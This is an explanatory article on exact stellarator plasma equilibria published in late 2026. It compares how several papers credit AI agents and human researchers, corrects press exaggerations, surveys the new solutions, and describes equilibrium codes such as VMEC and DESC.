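Issan and colleagues end their October paper with a short statement on how they used AI. They gave a team of Gemini 4 agents Landreman's September paper and a list of its open questions, and the agents proposed both new families. The researchers chose the problem, steered the agents and checked the results. Six other papers from the same autumn include similar statements, which describe quite different divisions of work between people and AI.

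### The October work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reacting to the output. The October agents worked as a small team in Google Antigravity, a development environment for agents.

The October paper answers Landreman's question about stellarator symmetry. This was probably the easiest of Landreman's questions to answer, because adding a suitable term to a known solution can break a symmetry. A vacuum field or an exactly quasisymmetric field would need a different starting point. Issan and colleagues do not report whether the agents also tried the other questions.

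Promising candidates appeared within hours, but they still needed checking and rewriting. The authors don't report how many candidates failed or how often they intervened, so it is hard to judge how much their steering contributed. The whole project may also have been quick, since the press was reporting Landreman's solutions by 30 September and the October paper is dated 7 October. But Landreman is an author of both papers, so his co-authors may have seen the solutions earlier.

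The researchers then ran several rounds of adversarial review, in which reviewers set out to find errors. They do not specify whether people or more AI agents did the reviewing. They also independently redid every derivation, checked it symbolically, refined the interpretation and rewrote the manuscript.

The statement credits the proposals to "Gemini 4" but says that Gemini 4 Argon, a particular model, drafted parts of the manuscript and wrote code for symbolic and numerical checks. It does not make clear whether Argon also ran the agents.

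Argon wrote checking code, so the checks were not entirely separate from the AI. Such code can pass a wrong result if it tests the wrong identity. The researchers' own derivations guard against this, and any reader who knows some calculus can repeat the test. Readers can't check the claim that candidates appeared within hours in the same way. It rests only on the report of the four authors, three of whom work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

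### Seven statements compared

*Exact nonsymmetric vacuum magnetic field with nested toroidal flux surfaces* (López, 2026), by a physicist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, constructs an exact vacuum field. The table lists each paper's reported use of AI. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Paper | Work credited to AI | Work credited to people |
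|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 filled in technical details, helped with calculations and wrote the Lean code | Set up the problem, wrote a detailed roadmap, guided the coding, checked all statements and proofs |
| Landreman | GPT-6 Astra Pro discovered the solutions and drafted parts of the manuscript | Confirmed all equations by hand |
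| Issan and colleagues | Gemini 4 agents proposed the solutions; Gemini 4 Argon drafted text and wrote checking code | Chose the problem, steered the agents, ran the reviews, re-derived everything |
| *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* | Gemini 4 agents assisted the research; Gemini helped with the manuscript and scripts | Posed the problem, guided the agents through the analysis, validated derivations and checks |
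| López | Agents using two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and two GPT models (5.6 Sol and 6 Astra) discovered the solutions and helped with code and text | Directed the agents, confirmed all equations |
| de Lacy and Sato | GPT-6 Astra Ultra assisted in the discovery; AI tools improved the text | Checked all results by hand |
| Enciso and colleagues | ChatGPT assisted with exploration, calculations, literature searches and drafting | Take responsibility for the results and arguments |

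No one reports that a model chose the research question. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues posed their question in July 2026, before any exact solution existed. The November paper on field periods takes up another item on Landreman's list, and its authors write that they posed the problem themselves. Landreman's two-sentence statement does not explain how he arrived at his own question in September or what he told the model, so it is impossible to tell whether the idea of stretching Solov'ev's field came from him, from GPT-6 Astra Pro or from an exchange between them.

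López gives the clearest example of an AI contributing an idea. GPT-6 Astra proposed a connection to a 1997 paper by the mathematicians P. Baird and J. C. Wood. Their method allowed López to build a magnetic field from one root of a cubic polynomial. Such a connection draws on two distant literatures, so a model trained on both has an advantage.

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues describe nearly the opposite arrangement. They planned the proof, and the models worked out the parts that the plan left open and gave mathematical feedback where it lacked detail. The researchers also pursued a separate computer-assisted approach at the same time, but abandoned it once they saw that the main proof would work. They switched to the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 late in the Lean verification and for proofreading, and they state that these two models contributed none of the mathematical content.

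The credit given to AI varies somewhat with the type of result. Landreman, Issan and colleagues, and López all credit AI with proposing or discovering the explicit formulas they obtained. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues and Enciso and colleagues wrote long existence proofs, and neither group credits a model with the central idea. De Lacy and Sato fall in between, as their solution is an infinite series that GPT-6 Astra Ultra helped to find.

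One explanation is that models are better at finding formulas than at planning long proofs. But seven papers are a small sample, and two come from largely the same team. The models also changed during the period, and Gómez-Serrano and colleagues did most of their work with models older than the one Landreman used. Authors may also describe similar help in different words, and none of these statements includes a transcript to compare.

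### Why a formula is easier to check than to find

A proposed equilibrium must satisfy four equations at every point: the three components of force balance and the condition that the field has no divergence. With explicit formulas for B and p, checking them takes only differentiation and algebra. A numerical test at a few random points will usually expose a wrong formula. The functions in these solutions are analytic throughout the plasma, so the error in a false equation is analytic too and can vanish only on a set of zero volume, which random points will almost certainly miss. If a candidate passes this test, symbolic algebra can then prove that it is exact.

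Finding the formula is much harder, because no general method exists for solving the equations without axisymmetry. A researcher has to guess a form for the field that is simple enough to solve but flexible enough to contain a solution, and most guesses fail.

The ι = 2 family from October illustrates the difference. One can break stellarator symmetry by adding a term that is odd in Z to Solov'ev's function Ψ₀ and then stretching the field horizontally. The simplest candidates are Z, R²Z and R⁴Z − (4/3)R²Z³. Each gives zero on the left-hand side of the Grad–Shafranov equation, so adding any of them to Ψ₀ still gives an axisymmetric equilibrium. The stretch works only if the vertical part of the magnetic tension depends on Z alone.

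Take the longest candidate and multiply it by a small constant c. To first order in c, the vertical tension is

−4Z + c(2R⁴ − 4R² − 8Z²).

This depends on R, so no pressure can balance the stretched field. The calculation takes a few lines by hand, and a computer can do it almost instantly.

The term cZ passes the test but gives nothing new. Completing the square gives

Ψ₀ + cZ = (R² − 1)²/4 + (Z + c/2)² − c²/4,

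which is Solov'ev's function moved down by c/2, apart from a constant. If one adjusts the constant in the toroidal field to match, the result is the old equilibrium at a different height, with its stellarator symmetry intact.

The term R²Z gives the October solution. The parts of the vertical tension that contain R² cancel, and no vertical shift can undo the change in the field. Issan and colleagues do not list the terms their agents tried, so this comparison shows only how easily one can sort candidates.

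Even when a solution satisfies the equations, someone still has to decide whether it is new and whether it has the claimed properties. The shifted Solov'ev field, for example, would fail on both counts.

The November paper on field periods describes the search for a form in more detail. It starts with an axisymmetric field, adds a vertical ripple that repeats N times around the ring, and allows three matching ripples in the horizontal position. When this form is substituted into the equations, the terms at each frequency must cancel separately. This reduces the three-dimensional problem to algebra and a few simple differential equations, whose solutions are mostly powers of the radius. The paper calls this a standard route to exact solutions and notes that researchers routinely use symbolic software for the calculations. Such software needs someone to supply the form, but an AI agent can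 propose one, run the algebra, check which terms fail to cancel and revise the proposal without waiting for a person at each step.

Differentiation is not always enough to verify a field, even an explicit one. In López's construction, it shows that the field satisfies the vacuum equations wherever the chosen root of the cubic is nonzero and distinct from the other two. But López also had to show that one root can be followed consistently around the whole ring, and that no two sets of coordinates lead to the same point in space. He used a program that divides the range of coordinates into small boxes and computes guaranteed bounds for each one. If the bounds are too loose, the program splits the box in half and computes new bounds for each half.

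De Lacy and Sato had to prove that their infinite series converges, since correct individual terms do not guarantee a finite sum. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues have a very long existence proof but no formula to differentiate. If an AI proposed a field of that kind, checking it would be a research project.

### How new the October step was

Issan and colleagues added one parameter to each of two known families. There is a strong case that this was a small step. Landreman had already found how to stretch a Solov'ev field and had named removing stellarator symmetry as a useful next problem. The extra term R²Z is a simple polynomial that represents a vacuum field. The change to the sheared family is even smaller. A constant of integration that Landreman took to be real becomes complex, and his proof of force balance needs almost no changes. An expert who set out to break the symmetry might well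 have tried both ideas early.

The speed is also less impressive than it sounds. Issan and colleagues correctly describe constructing explicit solutions without stellarator symmetry as an open problem, but in this form it had been open for weeks at most. Before September, nobody had an explicit toroidal solution with a finite rotational transform to generalise. Few people could have worked on the problem, so the fact that it was still unsolved in October is not evidence that it was difficult.

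On the other side, two terms must cancel for the tilted Solov'ev field to keep the special property that makes stretching possible, and the similar polynomial R⁴Z − (4/3)R²Z³ lacks that property. The solutions are exact for large departures from symmetry as well as small ones. They also filled a gap, since the earlier fields without stellarator symmetry had no formula that a programmer could use. Two groups of mathematicians outside the team, Enciso and colleagues and de Lacy and Sato, describe the October paper as removing stellarator symmetry from Landreman's families.

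On balance, the October result is a useful extension, and the larger discovery came in September. The October result shows that agents under expert direction could take a new paper and a stated question and quickly return a correct generalisation. Landreman's solutions are better evidence that AI can help find something unexpected, because no explicit toroidal example existed to copy.

### What the press got wrong

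Gómez-Serrano and colleagues first disproved Grad's 1967 conjecture in September, using a proof that people had planned. Landreman followed with formulas that he found with a model from OpenAI. The solutions in the October paper are further counterexamples to a statement that mathematicians already knew to be false. TechRadar covered that paper on 20 October in *'It's over, AI won'* (Udinmwen, 2026), with a headline that nevertheless says Gemini 4 Argon "shatters 59-year-old nuclear fusion conjecture in just a few hours".

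The few hours in the headline are the time it took for promising extensions of Landreman's solutions to appear, not the time for an attack on the conjecture from scratch. A summary attached to the article sharpens the contrast by describing humans as stalled for 59 years until AI found a way, but it omits the partial results mathematicians had accumulated since 1970 and the human roadmap behind the first disproof.

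Udinmwen is more careful in the text of the article. He credits Landreman's September solutions with contradicting the conjecture and says the result is not a breakthrough in power generation. He is also more specific than the paper, naming Argon as the model behind the agents. In another version of the headline, Gemini 4 Argon only helps to shatter a "theory". That version is still wrong about the timing, and Grad's claim was a conjecture he never proved.

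The Russian site iXBT had covered Landreman's solutions three weeks earlier, on 30 September, in *GPT-6 Astra Pro помогла опровергнуть 59-летнюю гипотезу о невозможности сложных стеллараторов* (2026). The article correctly reports that Landreman used the model to search for solutions and then checked the equations by hand. But its headline, which says in English that GPT-6 Astra Pro helped refute a hypothesis "on the impossibility of complex stellarators", misstates Grad's conjecture. The conjecture concerned only perfectly smooth equilibria and did not rule out stellarators, which laboratories have built and operated for decades.

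Landreman works at the University of Maryland and declares that he consults for Type One Energy, a company that develops stellarator power plants. By presenting him as a physicist from the company, the same article makes university mathematics look like progress on a commercial reactor.

The October result concerns equilibrium, although other coverage described it as a proof about plasma stability. The equations that Issan and colleagues solved describe the balance of forces, not what happens after a disturbance. Determining stability requires a separate calculation, which the October paper does not include. In November, largely the same team did that calculation for its next three families of exact equilibria and proved all of them unstable.

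Issan and colleagues claim no improvement in the output, cost or confinement of any reactor, although there were reports of a direct gain for power plants. The October formulas specify a field and a pressure inside a ring, but not the coils or heating needed to produce and sustain them. The researchers say the formulas can be used to test software that computes stellarator fields, which could help designers indirectly by exposing errors in their programs.

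## Later exact solutions: more periods, no symmetry, knots and vacuum fields

In the exact solutions of September and early October 2026, the explicit formulas all had two field periods, each equilibrium was unchanged by some rotation, every ring was unknotted, and no solution covered a field without pressure. By the end of November, six more papers had lifted these restrictions, though none lifted all of them.

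The three papers on plasmas with pressure use the same method. They solve for a map that carries field lines from a simple reference torus into space, rather than for the field at each point. Two labels identify each line in the reference torus, and an angle gives the position along it. A pressure that depends only on the labels is therefore constant along each field line. Zero divergence becomes a condition on how the map changes volumes, and force balance becomes a condition on how the map varies along each line.

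### Any number of field periods

Most stellarators have at least three field periods, and the Large Helical Device in Japan has ten. In *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods*, Issan, José, Landreman, Citrin and Tracey give explicit equilibria for every whole number N. Their map is

x + iy = C₁ e^(im₁ζ) + (C₂ + iηC₄) e^(im₂ζ) − C₃ e^(im₃ζ)

z = η + C₅ sin Nζ.

Here ρ and η label the field line, ζ is the angle along it, and C₁ to C₅ depend only on ρ. The whole numbers m₁, m₂ and m₃ are spaced by N. The field B is the rate at which the position changes with ζ.

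Three horizontal terms are needed because of the vertical ripple sin Nζ. Force balance involves products of two terms, and the square of the ripple varies at frequency 2N. Horizontal terms with frequencies m and m′ produce variations at the difference m − m′. Three frequencies spaced by N differ only by N and 2N, so they can cancel the unwanted variations without creating new ones.

The magnetic axis of the simplest case with N = 3 shows the cancellation. In units where the ring has a radius of about 1, the axis is

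x + iy = e^(iζ) − e^(7iζ)/49,  z = [2/(3√7)] sin 3ζ.

The horizontal field contributes 50/49 − (2/7) cos 6ζ to |B|², and the vertical field contributes 2/7 + (2/7) cos 6ζ. The cosine terms cancel, so the field strength is 8/7 all along the axis. The axis is not a circle. Its distance from the vertical axis varies between 0.980 and 1.020, and it rises and falls by 0.252 three times per circuit. With five periods, it rises and falls by only 0.121.

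For the magnetic axis to go once around the ring, one of the three horizontal frequencies has to be 1. It can be the lowest, the middle or the highest, which gives three families.

| Family | Horizontal frequencies | Field periods | Rotational transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, N + 1, 2N + 1 | N ≥ 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 − N, 1, 1 + N | N ≥ 2 | 0, or ±N if N ≥ 3 |
| 3 | 1 − 2N, 1 − N, 1 | N ≥ 3 | ±N |

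Every field line closes after one circuit, so ι must be a whole number. When ι = ±N, a line winds once around the magnetic axis in each field period, and the sign of C₂ sets the direction. In Family 2, the value of ρ on the magnetic axis determines whether ι is 0 or ±N. For N = 3, values below about 1.057 give ι = 0, and suitable values above that give ι = ±3.

The twisted plasmas of Family 2 are very thin because the map nearly flattens volumes close to the magnetic axis. For N = 5, the nested surfaces break down at a boundary label of about δ = 0.006, compared with 0.05 in Family 3. Family 3 therefore allows a larger plasma and a higher beta at the same transform.

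When the axis of Family 1 is at ρ = ρ₀, where ρ₀ is the length scale of the solution, C₂ vanishes and the field has vertical mirror planes. It then belongs to the class of untwisted equilibria that Lortz proved to exist in 1970, the oldest result on the subject, so Lortz's theorem now has an example in elementary functions. Unlike Lortz's proof, the formulas guarantee nested surfaces and do not require a low pressure. Because of its mirror planes, this case does not contradict Grad's conjecture. Family 1 with its axis at ρ > ρ₀ has no vertical mirror planes, and neither do Families 2 and 3.

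### No symmetry at all

All three families keep stellarator symmetry. De Lacy and Sato constructed an equilibrium in which no rotation, reflection or shift maps the magnetic field to itself or to its reverse. This also refuted the weakest version of Grad's claim, that a smooth toroidal equilibrium must have some symmetry.

Their map is an infinite series in the distance from a circular magnetic axis of radius 1. If y₁ and y₂ label a field line and θ is the angle along it, then close to the axis

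(R − 1) + iZ ≈ e^(2iθ) (y₁ + iy₂).

Because of the factor e^(2iθ), the line goes twice around the axis during one circuit of the ring, so ι = 2. The higher terms contain products of two, three or more labels, and the equations determine these terms one degree at a time. Earlier expansions of this kind, such as Mercier's, had no proof that the whole series converges.

At every degree, de Lacy and Sato find the part of the correction that points along the ring by integrating a known function of θ. Integrating a ripple of frequency j divides it by j, and convergence depends on this division. Every field line closes after one circuit, so j is a whole number, and dividing by it never makes the ripple larger.

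For field lines that do not close, the divisor is mι − n, as in the argument from rational surfaces. When ι ≈ 0.618, it is about −0.056 for m = 8 and n = 5, and about −0.021 for m = 21 and n = 13. Dividing by these numbers makes a ripple about 18 and 47 times larger, respectively. These factors can build up from one degree to the next and keep the series from converging. When ι = 2, the divisor 2m − n is either zero or at least 1 in size.

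A zero divisor corresponds to a function with a non-zero average over the circuit. Its integral would not return to its starting value, and the field line would not close. De Lacy and Sato choose the pressure coefficient of the same degree to remove the average. They then bound each term by the earlier ones and prove that the series converges in some neighbourhood of the axis. They do not calculate how large this neighbourhood is, so they have not proved that the series converges on the surfaces in their pictures, which use the terms up to degree 18.

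The symmetry disappears because the equations leave some freedom at degree 2. De Lacy and Sato use it to make the circular cross-sections slightly triangular, by an amount that varies around the ring as

ε(cos 3θ + sin 5θ).

At ε = 0 the equilibrium is axisymmetric, and its pressure agrees with that of Solov'ev's field through third order in the distance from the axis. For ε between 0 and 1, the third derivative of the pressure on the axis in the outward direction is

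−12 + 12ε(cos 3θ + sin 5θ) − 7ε² sin 2θ.

Any symmetry must map the circular axis to itself. Only a few kinds of motion do that, and the formula excludes them in turn:

- A rotation by an angle α preserves cos 3θ only if α is a multiple of 120°, and sin 5θ only if it is a multiple of 72°. Between 0° and 360°, the only common value is α = 0.
- A motion that reverses the direction around the ring replaces θ by α − θ. The cosine again requires α to be 0°, 120° or 240°. The sine requires 5α to be an odd multiple of 180°, and none of these three angles qualifies. This excludes every vertical mirror plane and every half-turn about a horizontal axis.
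- Reflection in the horizontal plane leaves θ alone, so the outward derivative cannot detect it. The third derivative in the vertical direction is 7ε² cos 2θ. The reflection would reverse its sign, which is impossible because its value at θ = 0 is not zero.

This test can exclude a reversal because the pattern combines a cosine and a sine. With cos 3θ + cos 5θ, the pattern would be the same at θ and −θ.

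Different values of ε give different equilibria, and the family connects smoothly to the axisymmetric one. As with Landreman's formulas, a designer cannot specify the plasma's boundary.

### Knotted rings and any constant transform

Landreman had looked without success for an equilibrium with a constant irrational rotational transform ι. Enciso and colleagues proved that one exists for every non-zero constant value of ι, on a ring tied into any knot. The fields are smooth and never vanish, their pressure surfaces are nested, and they can be built without any symmetry. The same mathematicians had already built knotted equilibria, but those had pressure jumps or a field too rough to differentiate.

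They start by drawing the knot as a closed braid, a set of strands that all run the same way around a central line and join up at the end. Alexander's theorem guarantees that every knot has such a form. The trefoil, the simplest knot, needs two strands that twist around each other by one and a half turns. With θ as the angle around the central line, a single formula describes both strands:

F(θ) = (cos 3θ/2, sin 3θ/2).

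After 360° this point reaches the opposite side of its small circle, and after 720° it is back at the start. At any θ, the two strands are at F(θ) and F(θ + 360°).

The plasma begins as an axisymmetric ring with a constant transform. *Seifert type magnetohydrostatic equilibria in rotationally symmetric toroidal domains* (2026) supplies suitable rings. Enciso and colleagues use a reference torus whose long angle runs through N × 360° before it repeats, where N is the number of strands in the braid. The map initially wraps this torus N times around the ring, like a rubber band wound several times around a jar. The N sheets coincide in space but are separate parts of the reference torus, so a small change to the map can move them apart. If they separate in the pattern of the braid, the axis becomes the chosen knot. If the map covered the ring only once, no small change to it could produce a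 knot.

One trip along the knot goes N times around the original ring, so the knotted plasma has N times the transform of the starting ring. A trefoil with ι = 0.5 needs only two strands, and its starting ring has a transform of 0.25. The proof requires the starting transform to be below 1, so a trefoil with ι = 5 needs at least six strands, four more than the knot itself requires.

To keep the plasma in equilibrium, the map that moves the sheets has to preserve volume, which keeps the field's divergence at zero. It also has to produce a current that is uniform over each flux surface when viewed in the reference torus, so that a pressure depending only on the surface can balance the magnetic force. Enciso and colleagues first find a displacement that satisfies these conditions to first order and separates the strands, then correct it to an exact solution with a version of the Nash–Moser method.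 Parts of the deformed plasma may still overlap, so the researchers keep only a tube around the axis that is thin enough not to intersect itself.

Small divisors return in this proof because lines with irrational ι never close. To avoid dividing by them, the team recovers the displacement for the affected ripples by integrating along the lines of electric current instead of the magnetic field lines. In the starting ring, the current runs straight around the long way and closes, so the divisors there stay away from zero. An energy estimate then shows that the remaining equations have a solution. To leading order, the estimate's margin is (1 − ι₀²)/3, where ι₀ is the transform of the starting ring, which is why ι₀ must be below 1. The proof covers every irrational number, including those that fractions approximate exceptionally well.

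On a knotted ring, ι depends on the reference curve from which one counts the turns, and changing that curve adds a whole number to ι. The theorem uses a curve that comes with the covered torus, which can differ from the standard choice in knot theory.

When the transform varies from surface to surface, Enciso and colleagues can still obtain any knot, but the solution has only a finite number of continuous derivatives. They first choose that number, r, and the proof then allows some small amount of shear that may depend on r. Each further derivative of the equations adds terms proportional to the shear. A small enough shear keeps finitely many of these terms under control, but the proof does not give one value that works for all orders. The smooth sheared equilibria with pressure are therefore still Landreman's second family and its October extension by Issan and colleagues, neither of which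 is knotted.

### Why vacuum fields are a separate question

All the equilibria described so far have a varying pressure, as Grad's conjecture requires. A stellarator also needs good flux surfaces when there is hardly any plasma. At low pressure, such as during start-up, nearly all the field comes from the coils, so the field inside the ring is close to a vacuum field.

Solutions are easier to find without pressure than with a varying pressure, but their field lines need not stay on surfaces. A vacuum field is the gradient of a potential Φ that satisfies Laplace's equation, ∇²Φ = 0. This equation is linear, so solutions are plentiful, and any set of coils produces one. The proof that field lines stay on surfaces when the pressure varies started from B·∇p = 0, which gives no information if the pressure is uniform. Most vacuum fields without a continuous symmetry have magnetic islands and regions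 of chaotic lines.

An equilibrium also does not become a vacuum field when the pressure becomes small. In Solov'ev's field, from which Landreman started, the current density on the magnetic axis is 4 no matter how thin the plasma is. An axisymmetric field needs a current in the plasma to have twist, so a vacuum field with a non-zero rotational transform must be three-dimensional.

Designers usually suppress the worst islands by adjusting the coils numerically, but this does not prove that a field has surfaces everywhere. In *Exact non-symmetric closed line vacuum magnetic fields in a topological torus* (2019), Weitzner and Sengupta found exact asymmetric fields with closed lines, but their "torus" is a flat slab that repeats in two directions, not a ring in ordinary space. The first exact vacuum fields in a real ring that have twist and nested surfaces but no continuous symmetry date from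 October 2026.

### A vacuum field from a cubic equation

López obtains a vacuum field from the equation

2iζ³ + (w̄ + 2)ζ² − 2zζ − w = 0,

where w = x + iy and w̄ is its complex conjugate. At each point in space this is a cubic equation for a complex number ζ. López picks one of the three roots and takes the magnetic field to be the gradient of its phase, the angle of ζ in the complex plane.

In two dimensions, any differentiable function of the complex number x + iy satisfies Laplace's equation. This works because the gradient of x + iy is (1, i), and the sum of the squares of its components is 1 + i² = 0. López's root has the same property in three dimensions. Its gradient is a multiple of

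(1 − ζ², i(1 + ζ²), 2ζ),

whose squared components also add up to zero. The root itself satisfies Laplace's equation, and it follows that any differentiable function of ζ does too. The phase is the imaginary part of log ζ, so its gradient has neither curl nor divergence.

The same property keeps the size of ζ constant along each field line. As a point moves along a line, ζ travels around a circle in the complex plane, and the line closes when ζ has gone around once. A second quantity, β, is also constant along the line. Writing Λ for |ζ|², López defines the flux surfaces by

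Q = 900(Λ − 0.15)² + 100(β − 0.02)².

Q is 0 on the magnetic axis and 1 on the boundary. Each surface is the product of a closed curve of labels in the (Λ, β) plane and one trip around the ring.

López checks the roots by computer using interval arithmetic, which bounds them box by box. The check shows that throughout the ring the chosen root has Q ≤ 1 and the other two have Q ≥ 2, so Q always identifies the right one. A quantity that vanishes where roots merge also stays above a positive bound. This separation of the roots also shows that the ring does not intersect itself.

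Every field line off the axis winds around it once per circuit in the negative direction, so ι = −1 on all surfaces. To rule out a continuous symmetry, López describes a general rigid motion by six numbers, three for its shift and three for its rotation. Requiring the field to be unchanged at two points gives six linear equations for these numbers. The determinant of the equations is about 0.0032, which is not zero, so all six numbers must be zero.

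Other polynomials of the same type seem to give further fields. One with a fourth-power term appears to have a knotted magnetic axis and ι = 3, but this result is numerical and lacks the guaranteed bounds of the main example.

### Vacuum fields with adjustable shear

López left open whether a vacuum field of this kind can have shear. *Exact Nonsymmetric Vacuum Magnetic Fields with Nested Toroidal Surfaces* (Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) gives examples with shear and others whose transform is constant and irrational. Its formulas use the Jacobi elliptic functions sn, cn and dn, which generalise the sine and cosine. Unlike the sine, sn repeats when its argument increases by a certain imaginary number as well as by a real one.

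The team uses curved coordinates u, v and ζ, where ζ is now an angle around the ring. The coordinate surfaces are a matched set of ellipsoids and hyperboloids in one family of fields, and of paraboloids in the other. In these coordinates, the potential is the imaginary part of a function of u + iζ plus a function of v + iζ:

Φ = Im[F(z₁) + F(z₂)]/κ,  F(z) = log(dn z − k cn z)/k.

Here z₁ and z₂ are u + iζ and v + iζ after a change of scale and a shift, and κ and k are parameters. The derivative of F is sn. The imaginary period of sn makes the field match up after a trip around the ring, and the turning points of its oscillation in the real direction provide the magnetic axis. The addition formula for elliptic functions, which is similar to the rule for sin(a + b), yields a quantity that is constant along every field line. This quantity is smallest on the axis and rises steadily outwards,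 so its level surfaces are nested tori. The rational surfaces among them have closed field lines and no islands.

For the paraboloids, the position in space is

x = sinh u cos ζ − sinh v sin ζ

y = sinh u sin ζ − sinh v cos ζ

z = sinh u sinh v + ½ sin 2ζ.

Seen from above, a magnetic axis with v = 0 is thus a circle of radius sinh u. It rises and falls by half a unit twice per circuit, which gives it the same saddle shape as the axis of Landreman's first family. In one example, the radius is 0.62 and ι is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 on every surface. Moving the axis changes ι continuously, so ι can take every irrational value in the available range.

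The ellipsoidal fields have shear. Two of them have ι = √2/7 ≈ 0.202 on the axis; towards the edge, the transform falls by 27% in one and rises by 2% in the other. In Landreman's sheared example, it changes by less than 0.1%. The exact size of the region with nested surfaces must be found separately for each field. Sengupta and colleagues do not determine which external currents would produce these fields, so the fields do not yet correspond to a set of coils.

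### Fields with current but no pressure gradient

Between a vacuum field and a plasma with varying pressure lies a third case. If the current flows exactly along the field lines, the magnetic force is zero and the pressure is uniform. Such a field is force-free and satisfies

∇×B = λB.

In the simplest case, λ is constant, and λ = 0 gives a vacuum field. Again, neither the pressure nor the current guarantees flux surfaces. In *Exact force-free three-dimensional toroidal equilibria and the sawtooth q(0) problem* (2026), Sengupta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the ellipsoidal construction to constant λ. They obtained exact fields with nested flux surfaces and, in general, no continuous symmetry.

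These fields bear on an old question about tokamaks. In many tokamak discharges, the central temperature follows a sawtooth pattern, climbing slowly, dropping quickly and climbing again. The drop, or crash, is connected with the surface where q = 1/ι equals 1. In B. B. Kadomtsev's model, field lines inside this surface break and rejoin completely during the crash, which leaves q at the centre, q(0), at 1 or above. Measurements conflict on whether this happens. On the TEXTOR and TFTR tokamaks, q(0) stayed at about 0.7 to 0.8 throughout the cycle. In one analysis of DIII-D, it rose from about 0.88 to 0.93 at the crash, while data from KSTAR favour a value of at least 1 afterwards.

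Another idea, due to J. B. Taylor, is that a turbulent plasma settles into the state of lowest magnetic energy that its fixed magnetic flux and helicity allow. Helicity measures how the field lines wind around one another. The resulting state is force-free with constant λ. In a straight cylinder, q falls outwards in such a state, so a central value below 1 would leave no surface with q = 1. This seems to conflict with the lower measurements.

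The exact fields show that a suitably shaped ring behaves differently. In the main example, q is between 0.995 and 0.996 on the axis and between 1.008 and 1.011 at the wall. It passes through 1 on a smooth surface of closed field lines, with no island or current sheet. The field is also a true energy minimum. Sengupta and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the plasma fits inside a ball whose radius, multiplied by |λ|, is less than about 4.49.

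Their search through thousands of cases found q(0) as low as 0.84 in very fat rings, and about 0.94 in rings of more usual proportions. The q profile depends on the shape of the wall as well as the helicity. Three rings with nearly the same ratio of helicity to squared flux had quite different profiles, with q rising outwards in two and falling in the third.

A central value below 1 is therefore compatible with a relaxed, minimum-energy core, but it remains unclear whether a sawtooth crash produces such a core. The fields have no pressure gradient, although pressure helps drive some of the relevant instabilities, and the paper does not describe how the unstable plasma would reach the final state. In a real crash, only the inner part of the plasma relaxes, and nobody has yet matched one of these exact cores to the plasma around it.

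### The solutions compared

The table covers the exact solutions and existence proofs from September to November 2026 for a plasma with isotropic pressure. It leaves out *Exact analytic anisotropic three-dimensional equilibria with nested magnetic surfaces, confined drift orbits* (2026), in which the pressure along the field differs from the pressure across it. No entry combines a varying pressure, three or more field periods and a sheared transform.

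| Solution | Pressure | Field periods | Rotational transform | Remaining symmetry | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Serrano and colleagues | Varies | Any sufficiently large N | Infinite | Rotations by 360°/N | Existence proof |
| Landreman | Varies | 2 | 2, or sheared | Half-turn about the vertical axis; stellarator symmetry | Elementary functions |
| Issan and colleagues | Varies | 2 | 2, or sheared | Half-turn about the vertical axis | Elementary functions |
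| *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* | Varies | Any N | 0, or ±N for N ≥ 3 | Rotations by 360°/N; stellarator symmetry; mirror planes in one case | Elementary functions |
| de Lacy and Sato | Varies | 1 | 2 | None | Convergent infinite series |
| Enciso and colleagues | Varies | 1 | Any non-zero constant; slightly sheared with finitely many derivatives | None | Existence proof, any knot |
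| López | Uniform, no current | 1 | −1 | No continuous or stellarator symmetry | Root of a cubic polynomial |
| Sengupta and colleagues, vacuum | Uniform, no current | 2 | Constant, including irrational, or sheared | Half-turn about the vertical axis; stellarator symmetry in some cases | Jacobi elliptic functions |
| Sengupta and colleagues, force-free | Uniform, current along the field | 2 in the main example | Sheared | A half-turn in the main example | Jacobi elliptic and related functions |

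## Testing equilibrium codes against exact solutions

The most immediate use for the new formulas is checking equilibrium codes, the programs that calculate stellarator fields. Designers depend on these codes because hardly any realistic stellarator shape has a formula for its field.

### What the codes compute

VMEC, which dates from 1983 and remains in wide use, assumes that the plasma consists of nested flux surfaces. In its usual form it describes each surface by two series,

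R = Σ R_mn cos(mθ − nNφ),  Z = Σ Z_mn sin(mθ − nNφ),

where θ is a poloidal angle, N is the number of field periods and the coefficients change from surface to surface. A third series describes how the field lines run within each surface. Any field built this way stays on the surfaces and has zero divergence, so the code only has to adjust the coefficients until the forces balance.

VMEC does so by minimising the energy

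W = ∫ [|B|²/2 + p/(γ − 1)] dV,

where γ is a constant that describes how the plasma heats up under compression. Suppose that every piece of plasma moves by a small displacement ξ, while the magnetic flux and the mass inside each surface stay fixed. The energy then changes by −∫F·ξ dV, where F = (∇×B)×B − ∇p is the net force. The energy is therefore stationary exactly where F vanishes. VMEC repeatedly changes its coefficients in the direction that lowers W fastest. A newer code, GVEC, also minimises the energy and also assumes nested surfaces.

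DESC keeps the nested surfaces but works on the force directly, calculating F at a set of points and adjusting the coefficients to make F as small as possible at all of them. According to DESC's *Basic Equilibrium* tutorial, the code normally uses more points than coefficients, and it can reach a difficult equilibrium by first solving a series of easier ones. VMEC estimates derivatives across the surfaces from differences between neighbouring grid points, whereas DESC uses polynomials that remain smooth through the magnetic axis. The first part of *The DESC stellarator code suite*, written by DESC's developers, found DESC more accurate than VMEC, especially near the axis, and about ten times faster at equal accuracy.

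The codes differ most at rational surfaces, where the current along the field can grow as 1/x, with x the distance from the surface. VMEC keeps the surfaces intact, and its grid spreads the spike in current over a few neighbouring points, so the computed current depends on the grid spacing. DESC's smooth polynomials cannot reproduce the spike either, and some force error remains at these surfaces.

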